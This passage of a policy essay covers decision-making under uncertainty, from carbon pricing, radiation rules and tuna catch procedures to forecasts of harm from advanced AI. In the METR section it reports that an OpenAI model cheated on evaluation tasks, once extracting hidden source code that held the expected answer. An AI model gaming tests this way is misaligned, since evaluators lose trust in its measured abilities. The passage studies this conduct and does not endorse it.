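A court had already rejected the argument that the benefit of reducing carbon emissions was too uncertain to value. In the mid-2000s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for light trucks by adding fuel-saving technology until the next improvement would cost more than it was worth. It gave no value to the reduction in carbon emissions. Commenters had suggested figures, including $50 per ton of carbon ($13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide), but NHTSA answered that published estimates varied too widely.

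In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by assigning no value to reducing carbon emissions. NHTSA argued that this was different from assigning a value of zero, but the court saw no difference. The judges acknowledged a range of possible values but wrote that the right one was "certainly not zero", and the agency's lawyer had conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon.

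Eight years later another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, considered the Department of Energy's use of the social cost of carbon, then $36, to help justify efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. Manufacturers objected, among other things, that the department had compared worldwide benefits with costs in the United States. The court accepted the department's explanation that carbon released in one country affects the climate everywhere. It upheld the standards and found that the department had "acted in a manner worthy of our deference", as reported in Climate Litigation Database's *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*.

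The rulings favour an agency that uses a defensible estimate over one that omits it, but neither court decided whether the damage functions were accurate. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also depended on NHTSA's method of choosing the standard that maximized net benefits, which gives zero weight to anything left out of the sum. NHTSA had included the effects on manufacturers' sales and jobs. The court didn't say that every rule needs a price for carbon. Clark said he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring one, and told agencies to consult the Justice Department about not following appeals courts that have required one.

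### "Close to useless"?

The strongest academic attack on these models came from Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who favours a price on carbon. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) concluded that we learn "very little" from the models and called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, although these have huge effects on the result. He also argued that the damage functions had no basis in theory or evidence, and that the models provided no information about a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most.

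Defenders of the models replied that modellers could assign probability distributions to the uncertain parameters and run the model many times. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck answered that this doesn't help if nobody knows the right distributions. He has a point, since thousands of runs with the squared damage function would never produce losses as large as those from the cubed function.

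Part of his criticism is out of date, because the damage functions EPA adopted in 2023 have an empirical basis, at least for temperatures people have experienced. His point about catastrophe still holds. Howard and Sterner estimated an extra term for catastrophic damage, but EPA left it out because it came from five older studies that relied on neither observations nor an explicit model of a catastrophe. That was sensible given the poor evidence, but it meant that EPA's social cost of carbon excluded most of the catastrophic risk.

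Pindyck's alternative is to ask experts directly. In a survey published in 2019, he asked economists and climate scientists how likely climate change was to cause various losses of world income, including extreme ones, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent an extreme loss. He then divided one answer by the other:

average social cost = present value of the loss avoided / tonnes of emissions cut

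If preventing an expected loss of $100 trillion requires cutting emissions by 1,000 billion tonnes, the average social cost of carbon is $100 a tonne. Pindyck's actual estimates were about $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 when he dropped outliers and kept only the most confident experts.

A survey of expert opinion is easier to understand, and nobody is likely to mistake it for a measurement, but it isn't obviously more accurate. The experts have read the same damage studies, nobody can check their forecasts in time, and confidence is a doubtful reason to prefer one expert to another. The calculation still needs a discount rate.

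Pindyck's criticism doesn't support Clark's policy. EPA notes that he has consistently supported updating the government's estimate rather than abandoning it because of the models' faults. He wants an estimate with a better basis, and his own survey produced one well above the $51 that the government later used.

The repeal of the vehicle standards shows how leaving out the social cost of carbon can affect a cost-benefit analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. EPA gave no dollar value to that increase or to the health effects of other exhaust pollution. At a 3% discount rate, its four scenarios ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion.

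Multiplying those tonnes by the earlier official prices gives a rough estimate of the missing harm, ignoring inflation and the timing of the emissions. At $7 a tonne, the added harm is about $58 billion, which changes the range only a little. At $51, it is about $420 billion. At $190, it is about $1.6 trillion, and if harm abroad counts, the repeal makes the country worse off in every scenario. EPA could have published all three results and explained which it believed. By publishing none, it treated the harm as zero, which is lower than the first Trump administration's figure.

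## Rules designed to work when the model is wrong

EPA put no price on carbon in its analysis of the vehicle repeal, but it could have reported the price at which the repeal breaks even. In the agency's most favourable scenario, the repeal gains the country $920 billion and adds 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, a gain of about $111 per tonne. Leaving aside the timing of the emissions and the other exhaust pollutants, the repeal is worthwhile in that scenario only if a tonne does less than $111 of harm. Readers can judge whether it does without trusting any particular damage function.

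### Break-even probabilities

Economists call this break-even analysis, and it also works when the doubtful number is a probability. A regulator should act if:

probability of harm × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the rule

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100, and a rule costing 1 would prevent half of that loss. The rule breaks even if the probability of the harm is 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%.

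If the experts' credible range is 0.1% to 10%, the expected benefit is between 0.05 and 5, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to adopt the rule. If the range is 5% to 10%, the expected benefit is at least 2.5 and the rule is worth adopting, so the regulator has no reason to wait for the experts to resolve the remaining twofold disagreement.

Agencies often use break-even analysis when they can't put a price on something. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of costs that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project's total costs exceed its benefits if an otter is worth more than $5,000. The example adapts one by Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In *Nonquantifiable* (2013), Sunstein argues that break-even analysis is most useful when an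 agency can put a lower or upper bound on the unknown quantity.

Without a bound on the unknown value, the agency can calculate what value would justify the rule but can't judge whether that value is realistic. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, describes his suggestion for such cases, which is to compare the unknown benefit with one that regulators already price, such as a life saved. That may help with valuing a benefit such as protecting otters, but it doesn't help with an unknown probability, because regulators have no standard set of probabilities for comparison.

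The other inputs are also forecasts. If the loss could be anything from 50 to 200 and the rule might prevent between a quarter and three-quarters of it, the break-even probability is between 0.7% and 8%. The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 2. That is reasonable for damage people can repair, but doubtful if 100 is everything they have.

### Minimax regret

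A regulator with no credible range for the probability can compare regrets instead. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best available option would have done in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the same numbers as before:

| | Harm doesn't occur | Harm occurs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | total cost 0, regret 0 | total cost 100, regret 49 | 49 |
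| Rule | total cost 1, regret 1 | total cost 51, regret 0 | 1 |

The regulator adopts the rule, since the worst she can do is waste 1.

With two options and two outcomes, this always gives the same answer as break-even reasoning with a probability of 50%, although it uses no explicit probabilities. Here it favours the rule at any cost below 25. Someone who thinks the harm has a 1% chance of occurring would find that threshold far too high.

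The result can also depend on options that nobody chooses. If the rule costs 30 instead of 1, its largest regret is 30, against 20 for having no rule, so the regulator does nothing. Suppose an official then adds another option, a total ban that costs 50 and prevents the whole loss. If the harm occurs, the ban would have been the best choice, so the largest regret of having no rule rises to 50. The rule's largest regret is still 30 and the ban's is 50, so the regulator adopts the rule. An agency could therefore get the rule it wanted by proposing a harsher option that it never meant to adopt.

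### Precaution as a decision rule

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, as in *Pfizer* and the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't specify which measure to take. The strong form bars an activity until those who want to carry it out have shown that it is safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that refuses to license nuclear plants avoids accidents, but the country may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. If it delays a new drug to check for side effects, some patients die waiting. He argued that people overlook this because they attend to only one of the risks.

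I think there is no good answer to this objection if the strong form is meant to be a general rule.

Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle has less force against a narrower law, such as one that makes a company test a pesticide before selling it, because the legislature has already weighed the risks on both sides. He accepts a form of precaution for catastrophes, provided that the measures don't cost too much or create comparable dangers.

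Methods that judge rules by the worst case are also weak because anyone can invent a worse one. An advocate can make the burden of almost any rule look small by adding a scenario with a loss of 10,000 to the regret table. An opponent can reply with a scenario in which the rule blocks a technology that would have prevented a loss of 20,000. Neither needs evidence, because the method ignores probability. The EU courts' refusal to accept a "purely hypothetical" risk is one way to stop this, since each side must then produce some independent support for its scenario.

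### A straight line down to zero

Many agencies use a protective default, an assumption that stands until someone produces good enough evidence against it. The most important one in radiation protection is the linear no-threshold model, in which extra cancer risk is proportional to dose. EPA made the same assumption about chloroform.

Scientists estimate how steeply cancer risk rises with radiation dose by studying people who received fairly high doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Regulators then extend the line down to zero dose. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that a dose of 10,000 millirem would cause roughly one more cancer per 100 people, in addition to the about 42 who would develop cancer anyway. That is an extra risk of about one in a million per millirem, or one in 10,000 at 100 millirem, the usual US annual limit for members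 of the public.

Nobody could confirm that figure directly. Researchers would have to compare two groups of about 38,000 people each to detect an increase from 42% to 43% with reasonable reliability. At 100 millirem the increase is a hundred times smaller, so they would need 10,000 times as many people, or about 380 million in each group. The groups would also have to match almost perfectly in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer.

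Some evidence does support the line, though. Richardson and colleagues (2023) reported in the *BMJ* on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom had received low doses over many years. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and the slope at the lower doses was, if anything, steeper. But even those doses were mostly larger than what a plant's neighbours receive, so a threshold below them remains possible.

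The default fails most obviously when someone treats its output as a prediction. If 340 million Americans each received 1 extra millirem, the formula would give 340 extra cancers. That figure is a fine reason to avoid the dose if avoiding it is cheap, but almost no evidence supports it as a forecast.

### The US review of the linear model

Because the model implies that every dose carries some risk, US rules have long required nuclear plants and hospitals to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), not just under the legal limits. This is, in effect, break-even reasoning. If avoiding one cancer is worth $5 million, then preventing 1,000 millirem of exposure, which carries a one in 1,000 chance of cancer, is worth up to $5,000.

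In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991.

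The proposal keeps the linear model and the existing dose limits but removes ALARA. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal also narrows where the model applies. The NRC reasons that the model may make protection overly cautious at low doses. It would replace ALARA with a "less-subjective, graded approach", under which facilities take stricter measures as doses approach the limits.

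The complaint about subjectivity is fair, since two inspectors can disagree about what is reasonable. But keeping the model while dropping ALARA is awkward. If risk is proportional to dose, cutting a worker's exposure from 4,000 millirem to 1,000 removes three-quarters of the risk, even though both doses are under the limit of 5,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the change, says in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency confirmed the science behind the model while abandoning the principle that follows from it.

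The NRC responds that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. That may be true of measured effects. The default exists because effects at lower doses would be too small to measure, so their absence from the data can't show that the doses are harmless. In late July the agency expected to finalize the rule within months.

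### Testing the rule instead of the forecast

Fishery scientists have done the most to design rules that allow for uncertainty in models. They rarely know how many fish there are, and the advice from a conventional assessment, based on one preferred model, can change sharply from year to year. So they build many alternative models of the fish stock, test each candidate catch rule on all of them, and look for a rule, called a management procedure, that performs acceptably across the set.

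*Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2021), from the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), through which governments set catch limits, traces the method of testing rules on simulated populations to scientists in Australia and at the International Whaling Commission. After the whaling commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, its scientists tested five candidate rules on simulated whale populations over 100 years. In some simulations the old catch records were wrong or the surveys overcounted, and in others many whales suddenly died. The chosen rule needs only past catches and survey counts, and it allows no catch if the estimated population is below 54% of its natural size.

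The whaling commission accepted the rule in 1994 but kept the suspension, so it has never used the rule to set a commercial catch limit. Norway, which objected to the suspension, uses a version with less cautious settings. Whaling therefore shows how to build such a procedure but offers little evidence of how well one works when it binds governments.

Atlantic bluefin tuna is a better test of such rules. The species has an eastern and a western stock, which mix in the open ocean. ICCAT's scientists built 48 main models by combining three assumptions about how many young fish survive, two about spawning and natural deaths, four about the size of the stocks and two about how far to trust the data on fish length. They added 44 less likely models as extra tests. In 2021 six teams were developing nine candidate rules, one of which used a neural network.

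The rule that governments adopted in ICCAT (2022) is much simpler:

- catch limit = k × J, if J is at least 1
- catch limit = k × J², if J is below 1

J is an index of abundance that averages, over three years, five measures for each side of the ocean, including counts of larvae and the catch rates of fishing boats. A value of 1 roughly matches a recent period when the measures were stable. The multiplier k sets how hard people may fish. Squaring J makes the limit fall faster than the stock, so at half the normal abundance, boats may take only a quarter of the normal catch.

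To soften the change for the fishing industry, the rule then multiplies the old limit by the square root of the ratio of the formula's result to the old limit. It normally allows no more than a 20% increase or a 35% cut every three years. Suppose k and the old limit are both 2,000 tonnes, and J drops from 1 to 0.5. The formula gives 500 tonnes, a quarter of the old limit. The square root of a quarter is a half, so the limit would fall by 50%, but the cap reduces the cut to 35%. The new limit is 1,300 tonnes, and if J stayed at 0.5, it would still be about 650 tonnes after two more rounds.

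Governments decided that an acceptable rule would give each stock at least a 60% chance of being healthy after 30 years, and at most a 15% chance of falling below 40% of the target level. Scientists ran the rule 48 times on each of the 48 models, or 2,304 times in all, so nobody had to agree on which model was right.

However, the pooled percentages can hide a bad failure under some models. The scientists gave some models more weight than others, partly on the basis of expert opinion. If all 48 models counted equally, the stock could fall below the danger level in every run of seven of them and the rule would still pass, since seven is just under 15% of 48.

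The test also became easier to pass. In 2019 government representatives wanted the 15% limit to apply throughout the 30 years, but the final version excludes the first ten. This was sensible because some models start with a depleted stock that no rule could rebuild at once. However, the main safety test now doesn't cover the first decade, when governments are most likely to be following this particular rule.

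### What happened to the bluefin rule

In 2025 scientists had a new estimate of the western stock, from a genetic method that counts closely related fish in tissue samples. ICCAT (2025) reports that adding it to the models raised the median estimate of the stock in 2016 from about 0.7 of the target level to about 1.0.

The procedure has an escape clause for "exceptional circumstances", and the scientists couldn't agree whether the result qualified. Some said it lay within the range the models had already covered, so the rule should stand. Others replied that it had changed their understanding of the stock and affected how well the rule met its objectives. The scientists gave governments two options, one from the existing rule and one from a retuned version.

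The existing rule gave a western limit of 2,568 tonnes for 2026–2028, about 6% below the previous limit. Under ICCAT (2025), governments instead set 3,081.6 tonnes, exactly 120% of the rule's result. The escape clause doesn't treat a total catch of up to 120% of the limit as exceptional, and governments used that tolerance to raise the quota itself. The European Union complained that they had "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum". ICCAT's press release nevertheless described both the western increase of 13% and an eastern increase of 19.3% as "based on the current management procedure".

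The decision is easier to defend because new genetic evidence suggested that the stock was healthier than people had thought. But the rule was meant to spare governments this kind of bargaining, and it was only in its second round when it called for a cut. The governments have promised to follow it strictly from 2029, although they may revise it in 2028.

The case for the design still looks good. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species Group* (2026), whose conclusions are preliminary, finds that conventional models of the western stock remain unstable and that leaving out one kind of data strongly changes the estimated number of fish. A catch limit based directly on those models could swing just as much. The formula avoids this problem because it uses only the abundance measures. However, the same uncertainty makes it hard to check whether the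 stock is meeting the 60% target.

A management procedure also fails if people stop collecting the data it uses. CCSBT (2025), a paper for the commission that manages southern bluefin tuna, says scientists should develop and test a new procedure if gaps in essential monitoring continue. Indonesia had also supplied too few tissue samples for three seasons, though the procedure could adjust for the shortfall.

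Procedures also take a long time to negotiate. At a meeting in September 2026, after ten years of research and mediation, countries agreed on one for Pacific bluefin tuna, with automatic cuts if the stock declines. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new harvest strategy*, reports that the countries failed to agree on one for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack tuna at the same meeting.

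### When waiting is worth something

When a rule is hard to undo, waiting for better evidence has a value that the simple break-even formula leaves out. A fishing fleet can catch more next year if this year's limit was too strict, but the owner of a power plant can't get back the money spent on a scrubber.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a harm is real. A rule would cost 10, which nobody could recover, and would prevent a loss of 50 if the harm is real. Acting now has an expected value of 0.3 × 50 − 10, or 5. If a study will determine in a year whether the harm is real, and only 5 of the preventable loss would occur in the meantime, waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × (45 − 10), or 10.5, because the regulator spends the money only if the harm is real.

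The answer changes if the harm is also hard to undo. If half the preventable loss occurs during the year, waiting is worth 0.3 × (25 − 10), or 4.5, and acting now is slightly better. Pindyck, the critic of climate-damage models, has made the same point about climate policy, noting that companies can't recover money spent on equipment and that carbon dioxide is hard to remove from the air. The argument for delay also assumes that someone will do the study.

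### The Montreal Protocol

A regulator can avoid part of this dilemma by acting now and making the rule easy to change. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by 1998. Negotiators agreed on this before scientists had established what was destroying ozone over Antarctica.

The treaty required governments to review its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels reporting beforehand. If the evidence justified changing the limits on a chemical already covered, governments could make an "adjustment". They would try for consensus, but a two-thirds majority was enough as a last resort. That majority must now include majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every member after six months, without ratification. Adding a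 new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments used the procedure almost at once, replacing the 50% cut in 1990 with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996, and they made further adjustments in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007. An error in the original forecast therefore took a few years to correct, whereas an ordinary treaty might have taken a decade to renegotiate.

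The Montreal Protocol had advantages that other rules lack. A small number of companies made the chemicals it restricted, they soon had substitutes to sell, and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. The evidence also kept supporting tighter limits, so governments never had to test whether they could loosen a rule that had turned out too strict.

Monitoring the air also mattered, because it caught emissions that countries' own reports had missed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chlorofluorocarbon, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

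### Do agencies revisit their rules?

Agencies often revisit their rules late or not at all. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. EPA set its first health standard for sulphur dioxide in 1971 and didn't revise it until 2010, and environmental groups have repeatedly had to sue to get overdue reviews finished. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed US health, safety and environmental rules for what they called planned adaptation, in which an agency commits to revisiting a rule and gathers new evidence to inform the review. They found few examples, including some air quality standards.

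This is understandable. A review uses staff who could be writing new rules, and it reopens a dispute the agency has already won. Companies that have bought equipment to comply may not want the rule relaxed for competitors who haven't.

Expiry dates put more pressure on an agency, but it can extend them. The EU approves pesticides for a limited period. Its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, but the European Commission extended it by a year because the scientific review was late. Letting the approval lapse would have banned a widely used product because of a missed deadline, which is hard to defend, but extending it rewarded the delay.

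These examples don't show how often such rules succeed, since researchers tend to study rules with a striking history. They suggest that it matters what happens if nobody acts. When EPA misses a review, the old standard stays in force, and whoever benefits from it has no reason to hurry the review. Under the whaling procedure, catch limits start to shrink by a fifth each year once the latest survey is more than eight years old, so those who want to hunt whales have a reason to pay for the next survey.

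## How forecasts of harm from advanced AI are made and how they have scored

No AI catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no record of such harm comparable to the yearly larvae counts available to scientists who advise on bluefin tuna. They therefore start with something they can measure, usually what AI systems can do, and infer the potential harm from that. They may extend a trend in test results, simulate how fast AI could speed up its own development, multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack, or ask experts. Forecasters can soon check some parts of these forecasts against events, but may never be able to check others.

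### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them. AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps, typically finish several times faster than people.

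METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do them as quickly as they can. It runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, 95% of 50-minute tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to alarm about a new METR result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% bar doesn't address reliability at all. METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed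 very similar trends.

In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If growth continues at a constant rate, the wait for a given horizon is:

days = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires about 3.4 doublings, which would take about 300 days at the fastest of these rates and 665 at the slowest. The forecast date therefore shifts by about a year depending on which past models the forecaster includes.

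The present horizon is just as uncertain. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

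In June METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these runs, and so does the wait for a horizon of one month:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | Days to 167 hours, doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
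|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 346 | 763 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 110 | 242 |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | already passed | already passed |

The 95% interval for the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. That judgement was sensible, but METR used the trend to interpret this measurement, so the measurement can't also count as a test of the trend.

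Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming they are. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably made the trend in time horizons look steeper than it was.

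The growth continued afterwards, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January table, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. At that rate, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than the 89-day trend but much faster than the long-run trend.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score the answers. METR says a two-hour task should be thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving, using less robust data. Horizons in those areas also grew exponentially, but their absolute lengths differed greatly.

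Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. This would affect the length of a horizon more than its growth. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as a representative sample would have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same.

Companies have begun to publish figures on how well their AI agents do real work. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

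Curves like METR's, drawn through the middle of those two bands, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon that barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to support a curve well, and the 80% figures lie well outside the bands. Still, an optimist could correctly quote the 50% figures and a sceptic the 80% figures from the same data.

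In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. He puts this time horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. He concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about current AI, and they do mislead anyone who reads a time horizon as a description of a working day at an AI company.

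Reliability matters less for some kinds of harm than for ordinary work. An employer wouldn't keep a programmer whose code worked one time in ten, but an attacker with the same success rate who can retry freely has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody knows how long that weakness in judgement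 will last, and a trend based on automatically scored tasks can't be used to predict it.

### Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. Others think progress will accelerate because AI will do more of the work of building AI. They simulate a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models.

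The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The forecast behind it used two methods to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each gap between those tests and real work.

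In one version of the time-horizon method, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters argued that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Yet the assumption has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever it starts. The table shows the months needed to reach 167 hours from two different starting points:

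| Present horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 | 31 |
| 15 seconds | 76 | 40 |

Under the accelerating curve, an AI that is 60 times less capable today reaches the target only nine months later. The forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so measurements of present models hardly affect it.

The pseudonymous critic titotal made this curve a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He checked the model's code and equations and found little justification for the curve's shape. He noted that an updated version of the model answered some of his objections but that most still stood.

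Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland accepted that Titotal had found some mistakes and paid him $500. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, although Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median date significantly. Titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on such a model. Some readers asked what they should use instead, since extending METR's trend line is also a model, and a cruder one. That is a fair question, but it is a reason to use the simulation to explore possibilities, not to rely on its particular date.

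The group's later AI Futures Model represents the loop in more detail. It tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and estimates how much a company needs before it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. Different assumptions about the shape of the curve can also lead to vastly different predictions.

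Lifland and his colleagues now prefer to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months, the gain reaches 4 after 18 months and the engineers are five times as fast. A company can measure its current uplift, but someone still has to judge how much uplift would make the engineers unnecessary.

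Such judgements can move the forecast as much as new data. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he therefore lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, and growth doesn't accelerate further, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

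Other modelers can also get quite different dates from much the same structure. In February 2026, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa published what METR (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Kwa's version predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

### The measurement inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, scores on the company's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

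*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR's best overall guess was a doubling of the pace, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If that share is applied multiplicatively, AI's part of the doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

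In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that figure of 1.7 and concluded that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

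Outsiders can check very little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

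METR also collected reports from employees, who on average thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence, because in a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

An accelerating benchmark index is still an observation, and a more relevant one than anyone had in 2025. It supports a shorter forecast, but it doesn't show that the loop will continue through the parts of research that need judgement, where models did poorly in METR's November tests.

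### Multiplying the steps to an attack

Even a correct capability forecast says nothing about how many people will be hurt. For misuse, analysts estimate that by breaking an attack into steps, much as nuclear engineers do for an accident. A simple version is:

yearly harm = people willing and able to attack × attempts per person × chance of getting past the AI's safeguards × chance of success × loss per attack

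Suppose 1,000 people each make 0.5 attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts get past the safeguards, a fifth of those succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year.

Now suppose each of the five numbers could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale:

combined factor = exp(√5 × ln 3) ≈ 12

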